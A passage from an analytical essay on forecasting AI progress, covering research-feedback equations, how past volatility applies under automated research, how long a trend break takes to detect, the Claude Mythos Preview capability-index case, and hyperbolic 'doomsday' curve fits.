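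Automation bottlenecks needn't prevent this kind of explosion if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough, but Chan and colleagues point out that there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip design added, and 90% with chip production added as well. These are rough guesses, and the slower chip loops raise the odds of an eventual acceleration more than the odds of a sudden one.

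### From labour uplift to pace

The same equations convert an increase in researchers' output into a faster pace of progress. If AI quadruples what researchers get done, and labour and computing power have equal weights, research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, the weight on each input equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on labour, quadrupling what researchers get done multiplies research effort by only about 1.6.

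Suppose research effort doubles and λ = β = 1. Software then improves at twice its old rate, while training compute grows no faster than before. In Anthropic's example of a year with ninefold total growth, software's factor rises from 3 to 9, which raises the total from 9 to 27. The natural logarithm of the total rises from 2.2 to 3.3, so a fourfold labour uplift produces a pace multiplier of 1.5. A pace multiplier of 2 would require software to improve at three times its old rate, which takes a ninefold labour uplift.

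Even the 1.5 is temporary if the uplift stays at four, because researchers use up ideas faster and new ones get harder to find sooner. If research effort otherwise keeps tripling every year, software improves fivefold in the first year rather than ninefold, and the pace multiplier for the whole year is about 1.2. Software's growth rate is 20% above normal at the end of that year and 6% above a year later. In the long run, software is twice as good as it would have been but improves at the old rate. A one-off labour uplift therefore raises the level of software over a couple of years, and the growth rate changes permanently only if the uplift keeps rising.

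Cunningham and colleagues use this logic to ask whether AI is now improving fast enough to sustain its own acceleration. They put the returns to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. Raising the ECI by one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and they think the figure has been rising.

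### What a data series would show

Before automated research feeds back into progress, the series is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a drift of *r* times the growth rate of research effort. A forecaster who knows both past rates can divide the drift by the growth rate of effort to get *r*, and so learn something about a future acceleration without using the volatility.

While AI is taking over the research, the trend line bends, and the bend is sharper if automation is faster or the initial speed-up is larger. Forethought collects estimates of the software speed-up that range from 2 to 20 times the previous pace, and calls them very speculative. The bend would also be easier to see in some measures than in others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a *narrow* acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other useful work. This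 would be obvious in a series on algorithmic efficiency but might barely register in a broad index.

The first few years after AI takes over the research can be misleading. The table applies the feedback equation to two invented cases, both with β = 1, in which software had been tripling every year, a gain of 1.10 in natural logarithms. In the first, λ is 1.2 and automation brings no immediate speed-up. In the second, λ is 0.8, but the pace of progress triples on the day AI takes over.

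| Yearly gain in software | Last human year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion, no initial speed-up | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.65 | 2.49 | 5.17 |
| Fizzle, threefold initial speed-up | 1.10 | 2.53 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

If the volatility were 0.3, the first year of the explosion would look like an ordinary good year, half a standard deviation above the drift, while the first year of the fizzle would look like a historic break from the trend. By the second year the two gains are nearly equal, and the only difference is that the explosion's gains are rising while the fizzle's are falling.

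A longer series would help, but Ord shows that no finite amount of data can prove that growth is heading for a singularity, because whether it reaches one depends on the returns at levels of capability that AI has not reached. Measured returns above 1 are limited evidence for an explosion. Ord also recommends watching how the returns are changing and how far developers can shorten the generation time.

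## Whether past volatility is relevant when the mechanism changes

The second forecaster's objection to the noise model has three premises:

1. Every estimate of volatility comes from years in which people did the research.
2. If AI systems take over the research, a different process will produce the progress.
3. A sample from one process sets no limit on the results of a different process.

If all three hold, six in a thousand is only the chance of a doubled year under human research. The chance of one caused by automation could be much higher, and the forecaster would have to estimate it from other evidence. Similar arguments in economics and physics help show how much of the past record this rules out.

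### Risks missing from the sample

By 1976, Mexico had kept the peso fixed to the dollar for more than twenty years. A noise model fitted to that record would have had zero drift and zero volatility, so it would have implied no chance of a devaluation. Yet Mexican banks paid much higher interest rates than American ones. The usual explanation, which economists generally attribute to Milton Friedman, is that depositors feared a devaluation. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell by 46%.

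Suppose Mexican deposits had paid 12% and American ones 7% (invented figures). Depositors who cared only about average returns would have been indifferent between the two if the peso had about a 10% chance each year of falling 46%. That probability could have been inferred from the interest rates but not from the exchange rate's history.

Economists call this the *peso problem*. Krasker (1980), in *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, argued that a small chance of a large change can invalidate the standard tests of whether a currency market is efficient. Twenty years of Mexican data would have made the extra interest on pesos look risk-free.

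Investors can sometimes draw on their experience of an earlier regime. The US Federal Reserve held interest rates to targets in the 1970s, let them fluctuate widely from October 1979, and abandoned that policy in 1982. Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, used interest rates on loans of different lengths to infer how strongly investors expected a return to interest rate targets. Those investors had already seen the Fed use targets, whereas nobody has seen fully automated AI research.

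Even a market price doesn't reveal the probability directly. *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) studies investors who borrow in low-interest currencies and lend in high-interest ones. This trade had been surprisingly profitable, perhaps because investors were being paid for the risk of a disaster that hadn't happened yet. The paper uses currency options, which work like insurance against large losses, to estimate how bad the disaster would be. It concludes that the losses would be fairly small but would come when investors valued money unusually highly. The premium for bearing such a risk therefore depends on how likely the event is, how much investors would lose, and how much the loss would matter to them.

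Burnside and colleagues admit that they could always choose values for an unseen event that would explain the profits. To check their explanation, they separately used stock market data to estimate how much investors would value money during such an event, and got a similar answer. A forecaster who appeals to an unseen AI regime faces the same problem, because some version of that regime will justify almost any probability.

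### When fitted relations change

Lucas made a related argument about economic policy, now known as the *Lucas critique*, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists fitted equations to past behaviour and used them to predict the effects of new policies. But people's behaviour depends partly on which policies they expect, so a new policy can change the equations.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Companies that expect the credit to disappear next year will buy sooner, while those that expect it to be permanent have no reason to hurry. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits as if companies believed every change was permanent. In Lucas's simplified model, a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one has about 4.5 times the effect that this method predicts. More data from a period with permanent credits wouldn't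 remove the error.

Lucas accepted that the economic models of his day forecast well in the short term, but argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a changed policy. The hindcasts of technology costs have the same limitation, since they show only how well a noise model works when the usual causes of progress continue.

Letting the drift itself wander from year to year helps with short forecasts but makes long ones extremely uncertain. Lucas thought economists were already doing something like this when they kept adjusting their equations to recent errors. If the invented measure has a volatility of 0.3 and its drift typically moves by 0.1 each year, the spread of one-year forecasts is only 5% wider than with a fixed drift, but the spread of ten-year forecasts is more than twice as wide. This also doesn't solve the original problem, because the forecaster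 would have to estimate that 0.1 from the years of human research.

The Lucas critique applies to AI only if automation changes what determines the rate of progress. Lucas's argument was about people who change their plans when they expect a different policy, and transistor costs don't respond to expectations in that way. In a footnote, he wrote that a random walk probably describes the effects of technological change well.

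In the feedback equation, the old drift no longer applies under full automation, because research effort then grows with the software itself. The old returns to research effort might still apply, and past data can help estimate them. Lucas similarly recommended estimating how behaviour depends on policy, so that economists could predict the effect of a change in the rules. Old data can therefore help predict a new regime even if the old volatility doesn't.

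### Extremes with their own cause

The physicist Didier Sornette has argued that some extreme events, which he calls *dragon-kings*, have different causes from ordinary ones. The name refers to kings, who can be far richer than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would suggest, and dragons, which are a different kind of animal. The opposing view is that a great earthquake is just a small one that didn't stop. *Prediction* (2010) associates this view with "black swans", extreme events that come from the same distribution as smaller ones and give no warning.

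*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) illustrates the difference with a stock market crash. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or once in 1,000 trading days. If daily falls were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, and investors should expect to wait about four million years for it to happen. Crashes of that size have happened several times in recent decades. The falls are not independent, because in a crash one large fall makes another more likely.

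Sornette and a colleague therefore studied whole runs of losses. About 99% of the runs fitted a single distribution, but a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the few largest belonged to it. Two thirds of the exceptional runs were crashes that followed bubbles, in which rising prices had attracted more buyers, who pushed prices up further.

An experiment on epileptic seizures offers a closer comparison of weaker and stronger feedback than market history can. Sornette describes how researchers gave nine rats a low dose of a drug that makes brain cells excite one another more strongly, and gave 19 rats the highest dose they could tolerate. Seizure sizes at the low dose followed a smooth distribution, with larger seizures steadily rarer, but the high dose produced an extra cluster of large seizures. Extrapolating from the low-dose distribution would have underestimated how common large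 seizures were at the high dose.

This is good support for the premise that a sample from one process doesn't limit another, but it doesn't show that AI research has a similar threshold. Apparent dragon-kings can also result from how researchers divide their data. Some seismologists think individual faults produce unusually many large earthquakes of a characteristic size, while others find that the excess disappears when they analyze the faults together.

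Sornette's theory also conflicts with the stronger claim that past data contain no trace of what is coming. According to *Dragon-kings* (2012), the amplifying mechanisms may be partly active during ordinary events, which would make some extremes partly predictable. Sornette's *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and several large falls in Chinese shares, but judging the method also requires a count of false alarms. Still, if AI is already speeding up some AI research, recent data could contain early signs of the feedback even if older data do not.

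### Feedback in past trends

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, which weakens the premise that people did all the research in the historical record. If progress stayed smooth with this feedback present throughout, perhaps more of it will have little effect.

The feedback equation gives a way to test this reply. Let research effort combine human researchers, *H*, with the technology they are improving, *S*:

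$$R = H^{1-s}S^s.$$

The weight *s* is 0 if people do everything and 1 if computers do everything. If the number of human researchers grows at rate *n*, progress settles at

$$g = \frac{\lambda(1-s)}{\beta-\lambda s}\,n,$$

as long as λ*s* is less than β. With the earlier values of λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the steady rate depends on the computers' weight like this:

| Computers' weight in research | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Above 0.83 |
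|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, compared with no computer help | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 5 | No steady rate; progress accelerates |

Every column except the last describes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a technology could have had substantial feedback for decades without accelerating. Going from no computer help to a weight of 0.5 raises growth by only a quarter, while going from 0.7 to 0.8 more than doubles it. A smooth record at low weights is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at high ones.

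The result depends on the returns to research. If λ were 0.8 instead of 1.2, giving computers more weight would lower the steady rate, because they would be replacing a faster-growing supply of human researchers. The reply is therefore right that past trends can contain feedback, so the second forecaster should drop any claim that feedback is new. But the smoothness of those trends isn't evidence that automation would be harmless. To judge whether it would be, a forecaster would need to know how much of the research computers were doing, how quickly that share was changing, and what the returns were.

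### How gradually the feedback arrives

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have long disagreed about how suddenly advanced AI will arrive, but both expect AI to speed up its own development. The LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes both and argues that they disagree mainly about what happens before that speedup.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that past progress is a poor guide to self-improving AI because whatever was producing the progress stayed roughly the same. Human brains, for example, improved technology without being much improved by it. Once an AI can rewrite the methods it thinks with, he expected its improvements either to run out quickly or to accelerate explosively. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

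He is right that in the fully automated case of the feedback equation, growth stays exponential only if λ exactly equals β. But if people still contribute and their number keeps growing, a wide range of values gives steady growth, as the table shows. Whether there is a sudden break therefore depends partly on how quickly the human contribution disappears.

Christiano expects a more gradual change. He thinks AI that can make the world economy grow by perhaps 50% a year will come before AI that can make it grow by 100%, probably years earlier rather than months or decades. Somewhat worse systems usually arrive somewhat earlier, and people will use them if they are valuable. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares this with the history of guns, which began as a poor alternative to crossbows and improved through many separate inventions. Nuclear weapons are a contrasting case, because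 a bomb with an essential part missing is nearly useless.

If AI research is more like the development of guns, the computers' weight in the table rises through the middle columns and the drift increases before the explosion. If it is more like the development of a nuclear weapon, the weight could jump from a low value to one above the threshold, and the old trend would continue until the explosion.

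Christiano doesn't rule out the sudden case. In a later online discussion, he put about 30% on the world economy doubling in one year without first doubling over four years, and perhaps 10–20% on something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario. He had meant the 30% scenario to be faster than anything in history, but another participant pointed out two similarly abrupt changes in estimates of ancient economic growth. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted the ancient figures.

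These odds can't replace the estimate of six in a thousand, because they are about the world economy and aren't limited to one year. AI research could double its pace long before the economy did. Still, even a leading advocate of gradual progress puts the odds of such an abrupt change at nearly one in three. His reasons for expecting gradual change concern how inventions spread and improve, and depend little on the size of past fluctuations.

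### The cost of claiming an exception

Forecasters can claim that almost any technology is about to change in a way its history doesn't reflect. In the same discussion, a participant suggested that a new approach might transform AI, and doubted that economic history could rule this out. The participant argued that if physicists had good reason to think a particle collider might destroy the world, the collider's small cost compared with the world economy wouldn't be reassuring. Christiano replied that people could argue the same about a new approach to fusion, solar panels or rockets, so the historical frequency of abrupt progress should already include such surprises.

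Both points seem partly right. A specific mechanism can justify departing from the historical frequency if the forecaster shows that the mechanism is unusual and likely to operate. AI Impacts examined 11 arguments for expecting a discontinuity around human-level AI and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

Many of the arguments for abrupt AI progress failed because they applied equally well to other technologies. One was that developers could quickly make many copies of the first human-level system. Manufacturers can also quickly make many copies of a new audio player, but it usually replaces one that is only slightly worse. Another argument was that human abilities improved abruptly compared with those of other apes, so AI abilities might too. AI Impacts replied that evolution hadn't been selecting for abilities such as science, so small changes could produce large gains in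 them. AI developers are deliberately trying to improve useful abilities, so they might make those gains earlier and more gradually.

The second forecaster's argument most resembles the one for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. AI Impacts noted that this wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, since each step could be only a little faster than the last. It objected that feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough, for long enough, to dominate events. It said the argument could become strong given good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, and if quantitative models based on current relationships predicted very fast growth.

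The AI Impacts review came out years before the recent estimates of the returns to AI research, which partly meet the request for quantitative models. The premise that automation would change the process is now better supported than it was then, but whether the new process would be explosive is still open.

We need to estimate the probability of that new process separately. In the six-year example, a doubled year had a 1.4% chance under the noise model, after allowing for the short record. If automation had a 5% chance of happening next year, and a doubled year had a 50% chance under automation, then automation alone would contribute 2.5 percentage points to the probability of a doubled year. The 5% is invented, and past volatility can't be used to check it.

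### What volatility can still do

The old noise model is still useful if automation doesn't arrive or has little effect. It also provides the null hypothesis, which a forecaster should try to reject before claiming that a new regime has begun. A year of fast progress is weak evidence of automation if the old process often produced years like it.

Volatility affects how soon a change becomes visible. Suppose the drift doubles and stays there, shocks are independent, and forecasters know the old drift exactly. The average gain will typically be two standard errors above the old drift after

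$$\left(\frac{2K}{\mu}\right)^2$$

years, where *K* is the volatility and μ is the old drift. With Farmer and Lafond's figures, this takes about one year for transistors, three for DRAM and nine for solar modules. Two forecasters could agree completely about the chance of a new regime and still expect very different amounts of warning, because they were watching different measures.

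## A sudden jump or a faster rate: what each predicts

A forecaster who is sure that a series has left its old trend still has to work out where it is going. One very good result could be a jump in level, the first sign of a change in growth rate, or the start of feedback acceleration. The forecaster needs later results to tell these apart, which can take a while.

### Three equations for one series

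Let *t* be the time in years since the change, and suppose the measure had been following the line *a* + μ*t*. Each hypothesis adds one term to that line:

$$\text{Level jump:}\quad y = a + \mu t + J$$

$$\text{Growth-rate change:}\quad y = a + \mu t + \delta t$$

$$\text{Feedback acceleration:}\quad y = a + \mu t + \tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$$

Here *J* is the size of the jump, δ is the increase in the yearly gain, and *c* is how much the yearly gain rises each year. After a jump, the gap between the series and its old trend stays constant. The gap grows linearly after a rate change and faster than linearly under feedback.

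A single result above the old line can't separate them, because a forecaster can choose *J*, δ or *c* to match it exactly. Suppose a model released two months after the change lands 0.5 units above the old line. These are the gaps each equation then predicts:

| Months since the change | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump (*J* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth-rate change (δ = 3) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
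| Feedback acceleration (*c* = 36) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 |

If each score also has a measurement error of about 0.3 units, the first result is weak evidence that anything changed at all.

The last row is far too steep to be realistic. Feedback would more likely start gradually, with *c* rising as the software improves. In the feedback equation with λ = 1.2, β = 1 and an old pace of 1 unit a year, the gap is only 0.12 units after one year, 0.55 after two and 1.58 after three.

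### How long the evidence takes

Take a measure with independent errors of σ = 0.3 units, *n* = 6 releases a year, and a slope that rises by δ = 1 unit a year. To keep things simple, the forecaster knows the old trend and the date of the change. If there was no jump, the new line must start on the old one, so the forecaster only has to estimate its extra slope. After *T* years, the standard error of that estimate is roughly

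$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{3}{nT^3}}.$$

The error shrinks quickly because later releases are both more numerous and further from the starting point. The extra slope equals two standard errors when

$$T = \left(\frac{12\sigma^2}{n\delta^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

which is 0.56 years, or about seven months.

If there may also have been a jump, the forecaster no longer knows where the new line starts. A high score is then no evidence of a faster rate by itself, and only the rise from one new release to the next counts. The standard error doubles, and the wait becomes

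$$T = \left(\frac{48\sigma^2}{n\delta^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

or about eleven months. Ruling out a jump always takes about 59% longer than detecting a rate change alone, whatever the noise and the number of releases. The formulas treat releases as a steady flow. With releases exactly two months apart, the third one passes the mark in the first case and the sixth in the second.

These are typical waits, and the actual wait would be longer about half the time. A forecaster who has to estimate the old trend or search for the date of the change, as formal break tests do, also needs more data. More releases shorten the wait. In tests on simulated data, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports detecting a doubled pace within two to three months under moderate noise, provided that all models sped up. With a hundred releases a year instead of six, the first formula also gives just under three months.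 If only one company speeds up, the evidence has to come from its own few releases.

Even a forecaster who knew exactly what shape to look for would need about 22 months to detect the gentle feedback case at two standard errors. By then, progress would be more than 1.5 times as fast as before.

If the noise is instead a random walk, the earlier formula for a doubled drift applies with δ in place of μ, so the wait is (2*K*/δ)² years, where *K* is the yearly volatility. Extra releases don't shorten the wait, because the estimate depends only on the first and last levels. If *K* is 0.3, the wait is a little over four months. But if 0.3 is the size of the shock at every release, the yearly volatility is 0.73 and the wait is 26 months. Ruling out a jump on a known date adds only two months in this model, because the jump affects only one change, so the forecaster can drop that change and wait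 for one more release.

AI benchmark scores probably contain both kinds of noise. A badly chosen set of test questions causes measurement error in one model's score, while a lucky discovery carries over to every later model. A forecaster who treats lucky discoveries as measurement error will announce new trends too early.

### What to prepare for

In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold. A jump worth one year gives developers nine times the effective compute they would otherwise have had, and the ratio stays at nine. If the pace doubles instead, the ratio is 9 after one year, 81 after two and 729 after three. A capability that people expected in ten years would arrive in nine years with the jump and in five at the doubled pace.

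A jump comes without warning, so any precaution against it has to be in place beforehand. Progress then returns to its old rate, which gives regulators and security teams a chance to catch up. A rate change gives some warning, but in the worked example it takes seven to eleven months to become clear, and by then progress is about that many months ahead of the old schedule. People who respond to a rate change as though it were a jump will fall behind again. If the rate has doubled, an annual safety review will have to cover two years of ordinary progress every time.

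Some proposed safety thresholds are meant to require a lasting change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests one for a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, measured mainly by the ECI. This requires a lasting change only if progress has to stay fast throughout the three months. If a developer can average over them, one release worth an extra year of progress would be enough, because that year plus the usual three months of progress adds up to 15 months of progress in three.

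### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 forecasters had to make this judgement about a real model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and restricted access to it because it was so good at hacking. In the system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic fitted a two-piece line to the AECI scores of its best models. The second piece was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend.

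*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the result, gives the slopes behind these ratios. With the bend placed at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the bend placed one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure comes almost entirely from the single step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The essay's author read the two scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 and 161, a gain of eight points, or roughly six months of progress at the old pace. The "over eight months" in the title comes from multiplying two months by the steepest ratio, 4.28, which gives 8.6. The six-month estimate is easier to defend, because 8.6 months at the old pace would have meant a gain of about 11 points, and the author conceded that the two methods disagreed.

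The two-month figure is also uncertain. Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a full release might have taken another month. Six months of progress would then have taken three months instead of two, so the pace would have doubled rather than tripled. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to test the new model well, so the error bars on its score were wide.

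The forecast depended heavily on whether this was a one-time jump or a new rate. The essay converts the steepest slope into a 50% time horizon of about 87 hours for Mythos Preview. If the horizon then doubled every month, it would reach 11,136 hours after seven months, more than five years of full-time work. If it went back to doubling every three months, it would reach about 440 hours, or 11 weeks, in the same period. The author thought the jump was probably an outlier but didn't rule out the faster path.

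Todd considered four explanations, which make different predictions about later models.

The first explanation is that the score was a fluke. One data point barely moves the best estimate of a trend, and Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so it might just have caught up. An outside conversion of Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale put Mythos Preview roughly on the industry-wide trend, which fits this explanation, though the conversion may contain errors. If the score was a fluke, later models should fall back towards the old trend line.

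The second possible explanation is an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A developer that scales up this much at once gets future gains early and can't keep doing it. The gap should then stay constant, or shrink as training compute returns to its own trend. This explanation's weakness is that nobody outside Anthropic knew how much compute the company had used. One outside guess, 10²⁷ operations, roughly matched the long-run industry trend, although it could still have been a big step for Anthropic.

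The third is that AI had started to learn general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes. A model that can handle a task of several weeks might then need little more to handle one of several months, and the time horizon would keep accelerating even if research didn't speed up. One reader objected that being able to finish multi-week tasks doesn't make junior programmers as good as senior ones at planning a project that takes years.

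The last explanation is that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. Todd doubted this. He preferred an estimate that AI had multiplied researchers' productivity by about 1.6, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI hadn't contributed significantly to them. The company couldn't publish the details, so outsiders had to take much of this on trust.

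Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible but couldn't rule out the others.

### The following months

Todd named five things to watch over the next three months: Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success, whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of labour uplift, and the price of renting computing power.

The time horizon prediction was the most specific test. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the close relationship between earlier models' AECI scores and their time horizons to predict 5.5 hours at 80% success and 40.3 hours at 50%. On 8 May, METR added the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a notice that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so only the 80% prediction could be compared. METR's estimate at 80% success was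 3 hours and 6 minutes.

That was weaker evidence for a smaller jump than it seemed, because METR had tested an early version from February or March, while the prediction was for the version Anthropic launched in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests. The same post lowers the prediction for the launch version to 4.6 hours after a revision of the AECI scores. Todd had put Opus 4.6 at about one hour, so even the early version's result was roughly triple that.

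Revenue was harder to interpret. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This total could have sped up even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic made up a growing share of it. The test was whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it had no more market share to take.

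The other two indicators were closer to the suspected cause. The price of computing power had been falling about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months. This could happen if AI workers were becoming more valuable faster than companies could add chips, but demand for new coding products could also explain it. Better uplift estimates would have helped most, but they are hard to get from surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and thought it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

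The next releases are the clearest evidence on whether the change was a sudden jump or a faster rate. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both landed on the old trend line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took Opus 4.7's result as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because of its extra size. In June, Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.29 on the AECI, compared with 158.91 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that the old line had "simply shifted up", because Mythos 5 was about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been, and compounding gains would have widened the gap.

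The numbers fit that interpretation. A gain of 2.4 points in about two months is close to the 2.6 that the old pace predicts. The steepest slope from April would have given about 11 points, which is hard to reconcile with 2.4. But the gentler slope, 28.8 points a year, would have given only 4.8, and each score is uncertain by about four points. The June result was therefore good evidence against a quadrupled pace but weak evidence against a doubled one.

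In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and became the first Opus model to rise above the old trend. Model size alone is therefore a less satisfying explanation for the departure from that trend. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and didn't interpret the score as a further change of slope. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 in September, and Anthropic described it as on roughly the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview.

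Taken at face value, these scores suggest the gap was closing. Anthropic's released models had gained about three points since April, whereas the old pace implied six or seven. A one-off training run that brought gains forward would produce this pattern, but so could errors of a few points in the scores, which Anthropic recalculates from a different set of benchmarks each time. The released models also didn't show everything the company could build. Its August risk report mentioned early signs of a potential acceleration, and METR, which later saw data on unreleased models, estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

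## Fitting hyperbolic curves and finite-time singularities

If feedback has long affected a series, its growth should have sped up as its level rose, and a forecaster can fit a curve to that speedup and extend it. The usual choice is a *hyperbolic* curve, whose growth rate rises with its level. Such a curve reaches infinity on a particular date, called the finite-time singularity. Three researchers calculated the best-known of these dates in 1960, and it has now passed.

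### How a fit produces a date

Suppose a measure *y* grows in proportion to the square of its own level:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^2.$$

Its percentage growth rate is *sy*, which doubles whenever *y* doubles. Dividing both sides by *y*² gives a simpler equation for the reciprocal:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{y}\right) = -s.$$

So 1/*y* falls in a straight line. The forecaster plots 1/*y*, draws the best-fitting line and finds where it crosses zero, which is where *y* becomes infinite. Here is an invented series:

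| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 1/*y* | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The reciprocal loses 0.02 each decade, so it reaches zero in year 50, 20 years after the last observation.

Cutting only the last value by 20%, from 25 to 20, would move the least-squares line's zero crossing to year 58, leaving 28 years instead of 20. Cutting only the first value by 20%, from 10 to 8, would move the crossing to year 43, leaving 13 years. The first point matters so much because taking reciprocals magnifies errors in small values, and in long historical series the smallest values are usually the oldest and least certain. Fitting logarithms instead reduces this problem.

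Growth needn't depend on exactly the square of the level. If *dy*/*dt* is proportional to *y* to the power 1 + *B*, any *B* above zero gives a singularity, and the time left is

$$\frac{1}{B\,g},$$

where *g* is the current growth rate. In year 30 of the example, *g* is 5% and *B* is 1, which gives 20 years. If *B* were 0.5, the same 5% growth would leave 40. The forecaster can observe *g* directly, but has to infer *B* from how growth changed in the past.

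### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that most animals compete for food as they become more numerous, whereas people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at keeping its members alive. Their fitted curve was

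$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

With an exponent this close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the singularity. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) notes that the curve implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The predicted date, 13 November 2026, had a stated error of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The 5.5-year error measures only how well the data determine the date if the curve is right, and doesn't include the chance that population would stop following the curve.

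Von Foerster and colleagues had two reasons for confidence in their forecast. The first was that it extended their record by only 4%. That 4% is measured in years, and over those years population had to grow from about 3 billion to infinity. The second was that earlier observers could have used the same equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years in Charlemagne's time, 110 years in Elizabeth I's and 30 years in Napoleon's. Those errors are roughly 25%, 25% and 14% of the time then remaining. The 1960 forecast, which they thought accurate to about ten years, had an error of 15% by the same measure. So most of the apparent improvement came from doomsday getting closer.

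World population kept up with the hyperbolic curve for three decades. It was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, according to *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms). The curve then rose above the actual population, reaching 8.3 billion in 2004 and about 27 billion in 2020, while the actual population is around 8.3 billion now, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

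The slowdown appeared in the growth rate before it appeared in the total. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts the peak of population growth at 2.1% a year in 1968, after which the rate fell by half. The curve required growth of 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% by 1980 and 3% by 1994. Actual growth must therefore have fallen below the curve's rate by 1980 at the latest, more than a decade before total population fell below the curve. Population had been above the curve, which hid the slowdown from anyone comparing only totals.

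Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but the paper ends by arguing that people could hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just above two children. Its forecast applied only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years.

### Why growth might rise with population

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more specific mechanism. More people produce more inventions, which everyone can use, so technology improves faster when the population is larger. Better technology then produces more food, which supports more people. If population always grows until income falls back to subsistence, these two effects make its growth rate rise with its size.

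Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22 for the years up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.11. This is strong feedback, because at that value the growth rate more than doubles each time population doubles.

The second link no longer holds. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, even as people grew richer. A mechanism is useful here because it shows what must stay true for the curve to continue. Someone who knew only the curve would have had no particular reason to watch birth rates.

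Automated research could restore this kind of link, because better software or more revenue can increase the number of AI researchers, as in the feedback equation. But the new loop would have its own strength and delays, so we can't apply Kremer's 1.22 to it.

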